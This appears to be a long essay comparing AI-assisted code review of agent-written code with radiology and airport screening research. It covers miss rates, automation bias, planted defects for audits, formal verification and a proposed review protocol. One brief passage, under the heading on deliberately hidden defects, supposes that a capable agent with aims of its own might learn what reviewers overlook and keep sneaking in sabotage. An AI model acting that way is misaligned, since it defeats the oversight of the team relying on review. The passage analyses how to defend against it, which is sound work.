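Performance fell by up to 25.5% on 800 further pull requests from two large private repositories, whose code the models could not have seen in training. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the diff, compared with 46% in the open-source projects, and the AI reviewers had more trouble with bugs that required knowledge of the rest of the system. They also did worse on larger diffs. People find review hard under the same conditions, so a team can't assume that the AI will do best on the changes its human reviewers struggle with most.

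Scores were much lower in Pereira, Sinha and colleagues' *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), which used 584 pull requests with known defects. The strongest systems found only about a third of the defects, and Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%. The two tests used different models and different bugs, so both results could be accurate. The gap shows that an AI reviewer has no single sensitivity that a team can look up, much as Ciurescu and colleagues concluded about mammography.

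None of these scores can be converted to d′, because every pull request contained a known bug and the researchers didn't measure false alarms on clean changes. This is a serious gap because most of an AI's comments may not identify a fault. Suppose an AI leaves five comments on each of 1,000 changes, 45 of which contain a fault, and catches 72% of the faults. Only 32 of its 5,000 comments, or about one in 156, would identify one of those faults. Reviewers looking for those 32 would themselves be searching for rare targets.

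Many of the other comments might be correct but less important. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) asked AI agents to search whole repositories for bugs. Evaluators judged 85% of the reported problems to be valid, but fewer than 9% matched a bug that the maintainers had fixed over an 18-month period. An unmatched comment may therefore describe a real problem that nobody thought worth fixing, rather than a false alarm.

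### Blind spots that author and reviewer share

In code review, the same model may write the code and then review it, a problem with no equivalent for radiologists. In Zhong and colleagues' data, the agent was reviewing its own work in 872 of the 928 conversations in which one agent reviewed agent code. A model that missed a case when writing a function may miss it again during review.

The evidence suggests that this risk is real but limited. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex GPT-5.5 wrote solutions to 116 programming problems. A second model, or a fresh copy of the first, then reviewed each solution without running it and returned a final version.

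| Author | No review | Claude reviews | Codex reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% correct | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex | 71.6% correct | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Codex improved its own work by 13 percentage points, so a model can find some of its own mistakes. Claude improved Codex's work by slightly more. But when Codex reviewed Claude's solutions, it repaired 3 and broke 13 that had been correct. These results seem to depend more on how capable the reviewer was than on whether it was a different model from the one that wrote the solution.

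False alarms matter more when the reviewer can change the code itself. A human can ignore a mistaken comment, but an automated process may apply the mistaken correction directly. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that detailed instructions can lead models to report errors in correct code.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) measured more directly which errors the models found. Claude Opus 4.6 had written 30 pieces of work, a third of them code, with 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by Claude together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%.

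This is weaker evidence for using a different model than it looks, because two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair. GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. The overlap in findings is a little more informative. Of the errors that either of two Claude reviews found, both found 52%, compared with 37 to 46% for pairs of different models. Different models therefore seem to miss somewhat different errors, though their findings still overlap a lot.

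Reviewers miss some bugs because they lack the relevant knowledge. Zietsman (2026) planted bugs in short functions and had AI tools review each function five times. Claude caught textbook boundary errors every time, including a wrong limit in a page-numbering function. People in the earlier experiments often missed errors like this, so an AI reviewer could help catch them.

The AI tools did much worse with rules specific to one field. In one function, Zietsman swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require for jets and piston aircraft. Google's Gemini caught the swap in all five runs. Claude, Codex and Amazon Q never did, and Claude's output described the swapped figures as the official ones. None of the four caught a violation of a rule about medical diagnosis codes. Zietsman planted only a few bugs, chosen to test this idea, so the results can't be used to estimate how common such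 failures are.

A written requirement can help more here than another model. In an early version of Zietsman's test, the functions' descriptions stated the correct rules, and the AI could find the bugs by comparing the code with them. Likewise, an AI reviewer has a good chance of noticing that `membershipLevel > 2` is wrong if the documentation specifies a discount at level 2.

### Prediction: commit first, then test the disputed flags

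Radiology research predicts that what a team gains from an AI reviewer will depend on whether the human reaches a verdict before seeing the AI's comments and on what happens to flags that only the AI has raised, as well as on the AI's accuracy.

Yang and colleagues' rates give a rough idea of how much each might matter. If human reviewers working alone would find 50 of 100 bugs, then at these rates the AI would find 40 of those 50 and 32 of the other 50.

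| How the team uses the AI review | Bugs caught |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 50 |
| The human sees it first, accepts its correct flags and looks for nothing else | 72 |
| The human reviews first, then accepts every correct flag | 82 |
| The human reviews first, then dismisses three-quarters of the correct flags that only the AI raised | 58 |

The three-quarters figure comes from Warren and colleagues' study, where arbitrators dismissed that share of the later cancers that the human and AI pair had flagged. Developers may behave quite differently. But in this example, seeing the AI review too early makes the team miss 10 more bugs, while dismissing its correct flags makes the team miss 24 more. A team that hides the AI's comments until the human has finished, and then mostly ignores them, would do worse than one that accepts the AI's correct flags.

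*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists automation bias among reviewers of AI-written code as still needing controlled studies. A useful study would give reviewers clean changes and changes with planted defects, each with a prepared AI review. For the changes with defects, some AI reviews would flag the defect, some would flag something else, and the rest would contain no comments. Some reviews of clean changes would contain false flags.

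One group of reviewers would work without the AI reviews. Another would see them from the start, and a third would submit a verdict before seeing them and could then revise it. The groups should differ most on defects the AI didn't flag. Reviewers who see the AI's comments from the start should find fewer of these than reviewers without AI, while those who submit a verdict first should find nearly as many. They may find slightly fewer if they know an AI review is coming and search less carefully, as people did with mammograms. If all three groups find the same share of unflagged defects, there is no reason to make reviewers wait.

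The researchers could then randomly assign every AI flag that a reviewer rejected to one of two kinds of arbitrator. One kind would decide after reading the code and the AI's comment, and the other would have to run the code on an input that the AI predicted would make it fail. Arbitrators who only read should dismiss more of the correct flags than those who run the code, especially when the fault is real but the AI's comment explains it badly or points to the wrong line. Those who run the code should also find it easier to reject false flags, because the predicted failure won't happen.

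Radiologists can't settle a dispute as easily as code reviewers can by running the code, so this is where code review has the best chance of doing better than the London arbitrators did. Running the code won't settle every flag, though. Running the discount function shows that a customer at level 2 pays full price, but someone still has to know whether the company promised that customer a discount.

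## Putting known defects into the review queue

A team can estimate how many defects its reviewers miss only if it knows where some of the defects are. To do this, it can add changes with known defects to the review queue and count how many the reviewers flag. Adding them might also improve reviewing, because people who see defects more often should be more willing to flag them.

It is hard to use planted defects both to measure a team's everyday miss rate and to make reviewers readier to catch defects, because the measurement is accurate only if the planted defects don't change how people review.

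### Measuring everyday misses

An afternoon test in which reviewers read twenty changes, half of them faulty, would be the easiest audit, but it would probably overstate how well they review. They would know it was a test and soon learn that faults were common, which should make them flag more readily and perhaps search for longer. Radiologists missed far fewer cancers in a similar test session than when Evans and colleagues inserted the same cancers into ordinary clinic work.

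Evans and colleagues avoided the problem in the clinic by adding the cases slowly and without announcing them. They gave each case a plausible medical history, and 46% of the cases had earlier mammograms for comparison. Radiologists learned that a case was planted only when they tried to file a final abnormal report. The researchers suggest that hospitals could routinely audit their radiologists this way, although setting it up took a lot of improvised work.

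A team reviewing agent code could plant about one faulty change for every 100 ordinary ones. If 4.5% of ordinary changes contain a fault, as the verified-fix rate suggests, this would raise prevalence only to about 5.4%. To measure false alarms, the team would also need to plant a few changes it knows are clean, because it can't be sure which ordinary changes are faultless.

### How many planted defects are enough

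Suppose a team plants 20 defects and its reviewers find 14. The estimated detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 85%. Reviewers who typically miss half of such defects, or only one in six, could produce this result by chance.

| Defects planted | Defects found | 95% interval for the detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 48% to 85% |
| 80 | 56 | 59% to 79% |
| 320 | 224 | 65% to 75% |

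About 80 planted defects are therefore enough to estimate the detection rate to within 10 percentage points. If the team plants one defect per 100 changes and reviews 200 changes a week, planting 80 would take 40 weeks. Showing that a new practice had raised detection from 70% to 80% would take far longer, because it would require roughly 290 planted defects before the practice was introduced and 290 after.

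Twenty known defects can still be enough to reveal a serious problem. If reviewers found only 4 of the 20, the interval would be 8% to 42%, and the team could be fairly sure that review was missing most defects of that kind.

These numbers are much too small for judging individuals. Each radiologist in the clinic saw about eight of the planted cases. A code reviewer who found 6 of 8 defects could have a true detection rate anywhere from 41% to 93%, so rankings based on such scores would mostly reflect luck. *Using Threat Image Projection Data For Assessing Individual Screener Performance* similarly recommends pooling airport screeners' results until there are enough to analyse, and drawing the tests from a large and representative collection.

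### From planted defects to real ones

Software engineers have long used planted faults to estimate how many real ones remain in a program, a method called defect seeding. If people find real and planted defects equally easily, then:

estimated real defects = real defects found × (defects planted / planted defects found)

If the reviewers who found 14 of the 20 planted defects also found 42 real ones, the estimated total of real defects is 42 × 20/14, or 60, which leaves 18 that nobody found. Given the interval for the detection rate, the number left could be from about 7 to 45.

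The assumption that planted and real defects are equally easy to find is a bigger worry than the interval. The earlier experiments showed that even two wrong boundaries can differ greatly in how often people catch them. Someone inventing a bug will probably think of one that fits on a single line of the diff, but many real bugs are visible only to a reviewer who opens other files. If reviewers find 70% of the planted defects but only 50% of the real ones, the 42 real defects they found are half of 84, so 42 remain rather than the 18 estimated from the 70% rate.

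The project's own history is probably a better source of planted defects, especially bugs that a reviewer missed and someone else found later. But nobody has found the subtlest past bugs, long-serving reviewers may recognise the famous ones, and last year's bugs may not resemble the mistakes of this year's agents. It seems safest to report a separate detection rate for each kind of defect and claim little about the overall rate.

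### Bursts of frequent targets

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) summarises the best-known attempt to keep searchers ready, a 2007 study by Wolfe and colleagues. Volunteers searched 1,000 simulated luggage X-rays, 2% of which contained a target, without learning whether their answers were right. The researchers scattered ten bursts of 40 images among these. Half the images in the bursts contained a target, and volunteers got feedback on their answers.

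The volunteers did not miss a larger share of targets in the 2% images than in the bursts. But they raised more false alarms than people usually do when targets are rare. Their d′ stayed about the same, so the bursts had only lowered their criterion for reporting a target.

According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and paired searchers, and only bursts of frequent targets made people find more of the rare ones. Chen and Howe report that adding frequent targets also helped if they belonged to the same category as the rare target. People found a rare tool more often when other tools appeared frequently, but putting a water bottle in 44% of the images did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%.

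Unrelated extra tasks don't seem to help either. In *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes*, people watched moving displays for rare or frequent events, and some also had to respond to an occasional red circle. The extra task narrowed the gap in miss rates between rare and frequent events, but only because people missed more of the frequent ones. If code review works the same way, planting changes that lack null checks will not make reviewers more likely to notice a missing permission check.

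Two follow-up studies tested bursts on cytologists, who look for abnormal cells in cervical samples, and on newly trained airport screeners. Both groups flagged more readily during the burst and in the low-prevalence images that followed. Unlike the volunteers in 2007, they also improved in d′. Chen and Howe suggest that rarity had reduced d′ in these tasks, so the bursts could restore it. The same could be true of code review if reviewers stop searching too early because they expect clean code.

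In *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, Hopkin describes five sets of images, of which only the fourth contained many threats. He reports that the screeners' improvement carried over to the fifth set, but practice might explain some of that. Wolfe wrote in 2016 that there had been no chance to try such bursts in radiology.

### How long a burst lasts

Chen and Howe say that the effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen trials, so bursts would have to be repeated often. A later and much larger study, *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022), found no such fading. People used a phone app to judge whether pictures of skin showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Each block had 80 pictures, and either half or a fifth of the pictures showed melanomas.

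People called more pictures melanoma after a block in which half the pictures showed melanomas and they got feedback. The shift was as large in the last 40 pictures of the next block as in the first 40, and it persisted even when the blocks were more than two hours apart. Wolfe compares it to learning a fact, which people don't forget within minutes. Blocks without feedback had no reliable effect on the next block, however common the melanomas were.

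The two tasks differ because the app showed a single lesion to judge, with nothing to search for. It is also unclear whether the effect of a burst fades with the number of cases or with time. A few dozen luggage images take several minutes, while a few dozen pull requests can take a week.

The feedback has to be selective. Caruso and colleagues analyzed 29 publications and found that rarity raised people's criterion more when they got feedback on every case than when they got none. In the burst experiments, people got feedback only while targets were common. A code team would end up doing something similar, since it can tell reviewers whether they caught a planted defect but can seldom confirm that an ordinary change was clean.

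Auditing and readiness also conflict over when to tell reviewers about planted defects. Reviewers who learn about each one straight away may start flagging more, and the audit would then no longer measure how they normally review. A team that mainly wants a measurement should reveal the results only after the audit ends.

### Planted targets instead of a second reader

In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each screening mammogram and a third settles disagreements. Chen and Howe tested whether the second reader's time could be better used. They compared a laboratory version of this system with a protocol in which only one person read each image and used the time saved to read planted images.

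Their participants, mostly students, searched for a faint letter T in visual noise. The T appeared in 4% of the ordinary images, and another 4% contained a similar-looking L, which stood for a harmless lump. In the planted protocol, about 42% of all images were extras that always contained a T, which raised the overall prevalence to 44%. Participants knew about the extras and got feedback only on them. The researchers calculated hits and false alarms from the ordinary images alone.

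A second experiment replaced the letters with blurred discs, which look more like tumours and are easier to confuse with the background. Each experiment had seven pairs of initial readers, and 13 of those 14 people took part in both protocols.

| | Letters | Blurred discs |
|---|---|---|
| Time before answering "absent", double reading | 13.5 seconds | 15.2 seconds |
| Time before answering "absent", planted targets | 22.8 seconds | 14.9 seconds |
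| Odds that planting gave a higher hit rate | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| Odds that planting gave a higher false alarm rate | 6 to 1 | Over 1,000 to 1 |
| Odds that planting gave a lower criterion | 11 to 1 | 11 to 1 |
| Odds that planting gave a higher d′ | 3 to 1 | 0.85 to 1 |

The odds come from repeatedly resampling the data, and 9 to 1 means planting came out ahead in about 90% of the resamples. With letters, people searched much longer before giving up and probably found more targets, but the evidence for a better d′ is weak. With discs, they searched no longer than before, and false alarms almost tripled, to around 20%. Chen and Howe concluded that they couldn't recommend a clinical trial.

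That conclusion is fair for a programme that already has two readers, but the experiments don't show that planting is useless, because they never compared a single reader who saw planted targets with one who didn't. The planted protocol also started at a disadvantage. In double reading, a flag stood if two of three people agreed on it. In the planted protocol, the single reader had to flag the image and at least one of two checkers had to agree. If each person independently flagged 70% of targets, double reading would find 78% of them and the planted protocol only 64%. Planting seems to have made up for the missing reader, which suggests it changed people's behaviour quite a lot.

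Planting defects on this scale would add a lot of time to code review. To raise prevalence from 4.5% to 44%, a team would have to add about 71 faulty changes to every 100 real ones. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take almost 12 hours, on top of the 17 hours for the real changes. Adding six faulty changes per 100 would raise prevalence to about 10% and take one extra hour, but nobody has tested whether that is enough to make a difference.

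### False threats at airport checkpoints

Airports have planted targets in screeners' everyday work for years. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. Schwaninger and Wales trace the principle to Broadbent, who wrote in 1964 about people monitoring radar or inspecting factory goods. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report that many countries now require threat image projection and that airports also use it to identify officers who detect too few threats.

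Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues say that many airports rely on projection to measure detection. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for security screening, describes a study of projection records in which the hit rate began to fall after ten minutes when workload was high. It fell by 2% at first, then faster as the shift went on.

There is much less evidence that projection helps screeners find real weapons. Projection raises prevalence and gives feedback, both of which affect people's criterion in the laboratory. But real threats are so rare that an airport can hardly compare how many its screeners catch with and without projection.

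Riz à Porta and colleagues note that some of the images projected in airport screening look unrealistic, either because of visual artefacts or because the scene makes no sense. Screeners who learn to spot the fakes will score well without getting any better at finding threats. A planted pull request could have the same flaw if its description or coding style gave it away.

Someone also has to collect the results. GAO (2016), the US government's audit office, told the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) to gather complete projection data from airports and analyse them nationally. HSToday reports that the data had been incomplete in every year the auditors examined, from 2009 to 2014, partly because of incompatible software.

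### Defects that someone has hidden on purpose

Unlike radiologists, airport screeners face people trying to get past them. Governments test screeners by sending inspectors through checkpoints with forbidden items. GAO's *Aviation Security* reports that covert tests in 2017 identified deficiencies in screeners' performance, and that the TSA had found deficiencies in its own covert testing in 2015. US airports were already using projection by 2017, so regular practice on planted threats evidently doesn't guarantee that screeners will catch a determined opponent.

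Miss rates from radiology are not a safe guide to deliberately hidden defects, because a tumour doesn't adapt to the person reading the image. Someone who hides a defect in code may learn what reviewers tend to overlook and choose the defect accordingly, and a capable agent with aims of its own might do the same. A team's own results with planted defects aren't a safe guide either, because they apply only to the kinds of defect the team thought of planting.

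An opponent can also try more than once. If reviewers caught 70% of hidden defects and the team did nothing after each catch, an opponent who made ten attempts would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. Detecting 70% of defects removes most of the harm from accidental faults, but it helps against sabotage mainly if the team investigates every attempt it catches and limits the damage that any single change could do.

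### Consent and the merge block

A planted code defect becomes a real one as soon as somebody merges it, whereas a projected weapon can't hurt anyone and a planted mammogram has no patient waiting for the result. The team therefore needs a block that reviewers can't override and that stops any planted change from being merged, however many people approve it. Evans and colleagues used a similar safeguard to keep their planted cases out of the official reports.

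Blocking the merge may not be enough, because a colleague or another agent could copy the faulty code from the open pull request into their own work. The team should close each planted change soon after the review and check that its faulty lines haven't appeared anywhere else. If it can't guarantee this, it should test reviewers on a separate copy of the project and accept that the results will probably overstate how well they review real changes.

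It is also safer to plant a whole change than to add a fault to a real one. A reviewer who finds the planted fault may miss a real fault in the same change (satisfaction of search), and someone would have to review the change again after the planted fault was removed.

Reviewers should agree to the planting of defects beforehand. The radiologists in the clinic study gave written consent, and a hospital ethics board approved the plan. A software team could likewise tell reviewers that planted changes will appear over the next year, without saying when. The announcement may make reviewers a little more careful than usual, so the measured miss rate could be slightly too low. But the damage to trust from planting defects in secret can be far worse. In 2021, the maintainers of the Linux kernel stopped accepting contributions from the University of Minnesota after researchers there sent them deliberately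 flawed changes without asking.

The agreement should also cover how the results will be used. If managers use them in appraisals, reviewers have a reason to flag anything that looks slightly odd, and the audit will measure this extra flagging instead of their normal reviewing.

### Prediction: more flags, and only sometimes better judgement

The laboratory results predict that bursts of planted defects will make reviewers flag more changes, including clean ones. Reviewers should get better at telling defective changes from clean ones only when they had been missing the defects because they stopped looking too early, such as a wrong value they could find by opening another file.

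To test this, researchers could have three groups of programmers review the same queue of changes for several weeks, with a serious defect in about 5% of them. The first group would start each week with ten extra changes, half of them faulty, and be told after each one whether it was faulty. The second would start each week with ten extra clean changes and get no feedback. The third would spend the same amount of time giving second opinions on changes from the main queue, because planting defects did not convincingly outperform second opinions in Chen and Howe's experiments.

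The burst group should find more of the defects in the main queue than the group that read extra clean changes, but also raise more false alarms. If the effect wears off after a few dozen cases, the burst group's detection rate should fall partway through the week. If people learn from bursts in the way Wolfe describes, the improvement should last until the next burst. If the burst group finds more defects without raising more false alarms, bursts are more useful in code review than they were in most of the laboratory searches. If the group giving second opinions finds as many defects as the burst group with fewer false alarms, a team would do better to use the time for a second reviewer and use planted defects only for the audit.

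## A review protocol built from this evidence

The procedure below combines remedies from radiology and code review for a team whose agents submit more changes than its people can comfortably read. "Tested in code review" means at least one experiment on people reviewing code supports the step. "Tested only in radiology" includes laboratory studies that used medical images. "Inferred" means the step follows from what we know about misses, but neither field has tested it directly.

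| Step | Error it targets | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sort changes by risk | Reviewers spend their time on changes that hardly need it | Tested only in radiology |
| 2. Keep changes small and put the riskiest files first | Reviewers never reach a fault, or hurry past it | Tested in code review |
| 3. Run tests, automated checks and, where possible, proofs | Reviewers read a fault without recognising it | Tested on code, without human reviewers |
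| 4. Have the human record a verdict before seeing AI comments | Reviewers look only where the AI has commented | Tested only in radiology |
| 5. Keep searching after a first find, and review the whole change again after a fix | One fault hides another | Inferred |
| 6. Give high-risk changes to a specialist who can't see the first review | Two reviewers miss the same faults | Tested only in radiology, with mixed results for hiding the first review |
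| 7. Settle disputes by a written rule | Someone dismisses a correct flag | Inferred |
| 8. Audit the results | The team doesn't know what it misses | Tested only in radiology |

Nobody has tested the eight steps together, and some may interfere with others. For example, step 6 may make the first reviewer less careful.

### Sorting changes and keeping them small

Software should set the risk level from the files a change touches rather than from the agent's description, because an agent that has misunderstood its change will probably misjudge the risk too. Osmani (2026), in *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, offers a sensible starting rule. If a change touches login code, payments, secrets such as passwords, or input from untrusted sources, a person should think through how an attacker could abuse it, and a security tool should scan it before the merge.

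A list of sensitive folders is much cruder than the AI risk scores in the MASAI screening trial, so the team should check that its sorting works. Each week, the team could review a random sample of low-risk changes as if they were high-risk and count the defects.

Osmani also wants every pull request to state its purpose, evidence that it works, its risk level, which parts AI wrote, and one or two places that need human attention. Practitioners surveyed for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* asked for similar things, including a limited scope and someone to maintain the code after it is merged. There is no evidence yet that meeting these preferences reduces misses. Telling reviewers where to look may even do harm if they neglect the rest of the code, so it seems safer to point out those places after their first reading.

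People review small changes significantly better, according to *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, which cites work by Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli. Their paper, *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, reports an experiment with 50 participants.

The number of lines in a change is only a rough measure of how hard it is to review. In *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?* (Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues, 2022), developers found 7.5% of the defects in a 490-line change but only 2.4% in a 233-line one. The shorter change had more complicated logic and was split into 21 separate pieces of code rather than 15. The defects also differed, so we can't be sure why developers found fewer of them in the shorter change, but limiting each pull request to one purpose seems more sensible than limiting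 lines alone.

Splitting a change can also hide a fault. If one pull request makes a function return seconds instead of milliseconds, and another contains the code that calls it, neither diff shows the problem. The team should keep such changes together or show the reviewer both.

The riskiest file in a pull request should come first, because Fregnan and colleagues' participants found the boundary defect more often when it was in the first file. Reordering doesn't give reviewers more attention, so they will probably miss more in the files that move to the end, which should be the ones where a mistake matters least.

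### Checks that don't depend on attention

Automatic checks work as well on the thirtieth file as on the first. Zietsman wants teams to begin with executable specifications, which are examples of required behaviour that a computer can run against the code. For the discount function, one example would be that a customer at membership level 2 gets 10% off.

Examples like this caught all 15 bugs in Zietsman's three experiments, including those that the AI reviewers missed. Zietsman acknowledges that the test was unfair because the examples targeted bugs whose location was already known. But the examples also have a lasting benefit, because if an agent later removes a necessary check while tidying up the function, the example will fail immediately.

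Formal verification goes further than testing one input at a time, because a formal proof covers every input that meets the stated conditions. A small program called a proof checker confirms that each step of the proof is valid. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this suits AI well, because the checker will reject an invalid proof however much nonsense the AI produces. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have humans review it.

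Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, working with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), these proofs show that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They don't show that the libraries are correct in every respect. They cover only inputs under 64 megabytes at 239 entry points, where test programs feed data into a library. They also assume a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor, a type much less common than the x86 processors in most PCs and servers.

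The x86 limitation is already starting to disappear. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) announced a proof that covers an x86 program running on Linux from start to finish. Proofs about the compiled program also remove the need to trust the compiler.

A program can pass a proof like this and still do the wrong thing. The faulty discount function never crashes. A proof can rule out its fault only if somebody states that levels 2 to 4 get the discount. If an agent writes both the code and that statement, it may write "above level 2" in both, and the proof will succeed.

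Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, make the same point about proofs in general, stressing that a proof covers only its own specification and its own model of the program. They work for a verification company and think highly of AI-written proofs as a way to find bugs, citing the head of Anthropic's Claude Code, who got 16 pull requests fixing bugs from a couple of short prompts. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is also optimistic about formal verification but warns that verified systems can still have bugs.

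People still have to judge whether the specification describes what the company wants and whether the model matches the real system. A specification is often shorter than the code, so this may take less reading. But reviewers are still looking for rare faults, and if a requirement was forgotten, there is no text for them to notice. Braz and colleagues cite two older studies in which a checklist made no significant difference to how many defects people found when inspecting written requirements.

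### Checklists and guided review

The evidence that checklists help reviewers with the work automatic checks leave to them is weak. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues asked 67 professional developers to review three changes containing 3, 9 and 10 defects. One group reviewed them however they liked, and another had an 18-item checklist beside the code. The third had a guided checklist that showed the relevant items for one piece of code at a time and required reviewers to tick them before moving on.

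| Defects found (average) | No guidance | Checklist | Guided checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31-line change | 7.4% | 13.6% | 20.0% |
| 490-line change | 8.6% | 7.4% | 5.9% |
| 233-line change with complicated logic | 1.2% | 4.0% | 2.3% |
| All three changes | 7.0% | 9.7% | 7.3% |
| Average time for all three | 51 minutes | 52 minutes | 82 minutes |

The overall differences in defects found could easily be due to chance. The researchers see a hint that the guided checklist helps with simple changes and the ordinary checklist with complicated ones, but they made many comparisons, so a few promising results could appear by chance.

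All three groups did badly. About 72% of the participants didn't regularly review code, and 39 of the 67 had already worked more than eight hours that day. They also read fast. The group without guidance averaged 15 minutes on the 490-line change, or nearly 2,000 lines an hour. The checklist was probably better than most, because it had at least one relevant item for every defect.

More experienced reviewers didn't clearly benefit from a checklist either. Adding a security checklist made no significant difference in Braz and colleagues' experiment, where 65% of the 150 participants reviewed code every day. The experiment used only two kinds of vulnerability, an error message that revealed sensitive information and a weak encryption method, so a checklist might still help with others.

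Good reviewers may not want to read code in a fixed order. *Code Review Comprehension* (2025) observed experts recommended as great reviewers and found that they read opportunistically. A guide that dictates the order could interrupt this.

Step-by-step guides seem to help with debugging. In *Explicit Programming Strategies* (2019), developers who followed one were about twice as likely to make more progress in locating a fault. In a design task, guided developers wrote more tests but didn't meet significantly more of the requirements. The debugging result may not carry over to code review, because someone debugging already knows a fault exists and a reviewer usually doesn't.

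A guide might at least stop reviewers from skipping code. In *Towards debiasing code review support*, Jetzen, Devroey and colleagues (2024) tried one that led reviewers through the author's explanations of each change. Nobody skipped any changes, but the researchers tested only usability, with a few people. They also noted that the guide could bias reviewers' comments.

Most radiologists now use a similar tool, structured reporting, in which they fill in a template with set headings instead of dictating freely. It makes reports clearer and more complete, and the headings may remind less experienced readers to check every area. Chotai and colleagues recommend it to protect against lapses of attention, but they don't report that it lowered anyone's miss rate. It may not, since readers with a checklist in Berbaum and colleagues' experiment seemed to do worse on every X-ray.

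The protocol therefore uses a short form instead of a long checklist. The reviewer records whether they flag or pass the change, how suspicious they are on a scale from 0 to 100, which inputs they tried, and which unchanged files they opened. For a high-risk change, the form also includes one specific task, such as looking for a way around a permission check. The form may not prevent many misses, but it gives the team a clear verdict on every change, which GitHub comments often don't.

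### From the first verdict to the merge

Suppose an agent changes the discount function and the code that charges customers' cards. The software marks the change as high-risk because it touches payments.

Osmani recommends an AI review as a first pass, which seems to conflict with hiding AI comments from the human reviewer. The team can do both if the agent gets an AI review and fixes any confirmed problems before opening the pull request. The human then sees better code and no comments. The drawback is that the remaining faults will be rarer and probably harder to find.

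The first reviewer reads the task the agent received, then the diff, and only then the agent's account of what it did. This order follows Chotai and colleagues' advice that radiologists look at the images before reading earlier reports. Once the reviewer submits the form, the software shows the comments from a new AI review. The reviewer can add to their verdict, but the original stays on record.

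If the reviewer finds a password in the code, they report it and keep reading to the end of the diff. After the agent removes the password, someone has to read the whole diff again. On a high-risk change, the specialist can do this, so the second full reading takes no extra time. Using the specialist may also work better than having the first reviewer reread the diff. On a low-risk change, the team could skip the second full reading if the first fault was trivial.

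The software should assign the specialist automatically. When Jetzen and colleagues gave reviewers a way to ask an expert, most didn't use it, either because they felt experienced enough or because they didn't want to annoy a senior colleague. The specialist should see the first review only after submitting their own.

The dispute rule can be short:

1. If a comment names an input that should make the code fail, someone runs the code on that input.
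2. If people disagree about what the code should do, the person responsible for the feature decides, and the answer becomes a test.
3. If this doesn't settle the matter, a high-risk change waits, while a low-risk change can merge with the objection on record.

A record of dismissed objections lets the team check later how many were right, as the Norwegian screening programme could with the women it decided not to call back.

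### Learning from misses without keeping score

The team can use planted defects to measure how often reviewers miss faults, but it also needs to learn from the real faults that reach users. Radiologists learn from real errors in two main ways. In scored peer review, they reread some of their colleagues' old cases and grade any disagreements. In peer learning, they discuss mistakes and good catches as a group, without grades or blame.

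The case for peer learning is mostly about incentives. People may go easy on colleagues who will grade them in return, and they have little reason to volunteer a mistake that will count against them. More radiology departments are adopting peer learning, and accrediting organisations accept it. That shows radiologists find it workable, but not that it makes them miss less. Peer learning also can't produce a miss rate, because people choose which cases to discuss.

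Scores for individual code reviewers would mostly reflect luck. If 10 serious defects a week are spread across 20 reviewers, each reviewer sees only about one every two weeks.

A team could instead spend half an hour a week on defects that escaped review. Someone would trace each defect to the change that introduced it and invite the person who approved that change, who might otherwise never hear about the defect. The group would ask whether the reviewer never saw the fault, didn't recognise it or dismissed it. The team may need to change the order in which reviewers see files if the fault went unseen, or add a test if it was seen but not recognised.

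### What 1,000 changes a week would cost

A rough budget can show whether second reviews are worth the time. Every input below is an assumption.

| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Serious defects per 1,000 changes | 10 | Chosen for the example |
| Time per review | 15 minutes | Averages of 14 to 17 minutes per change without guidance in Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues' experiment |
| Defects that one reviewer finds | 50% | Chosen for the example |
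| Defects that two reviewers find | 59% | The earlier example of easy and hard faults |
| Serious defects in the riskiest fifth of changes | 6 of the 10 | Guess |
| Clean changes that each reviewer flags | 5%, independently | Guess |

With these inputs, the three arrangements compare as follows:

| Each week | One reviewer for all | Two for all | Two for the riskiest fifth, one for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
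| Hours of review | 250 | 500 | 300 |
| Serious defects that escape | 5.0 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| False alarms | 50 | 97 | 59 |
| Extra hours per extra defect caught | – | 278 | 93 |

One reviewer is enough if an escaped defect takes up less than about 93 hours of the team's time. Above that, a second review of the riskiest fifth of changes saves more time than it takes. Extending second reviews to the other 800 changes takes 200 more hours and catches 0.36 more defects, so it saves time only if an escaped defect takes up over 550 hours. Counting the time people spend on false alarms would raise these thresholds a little.

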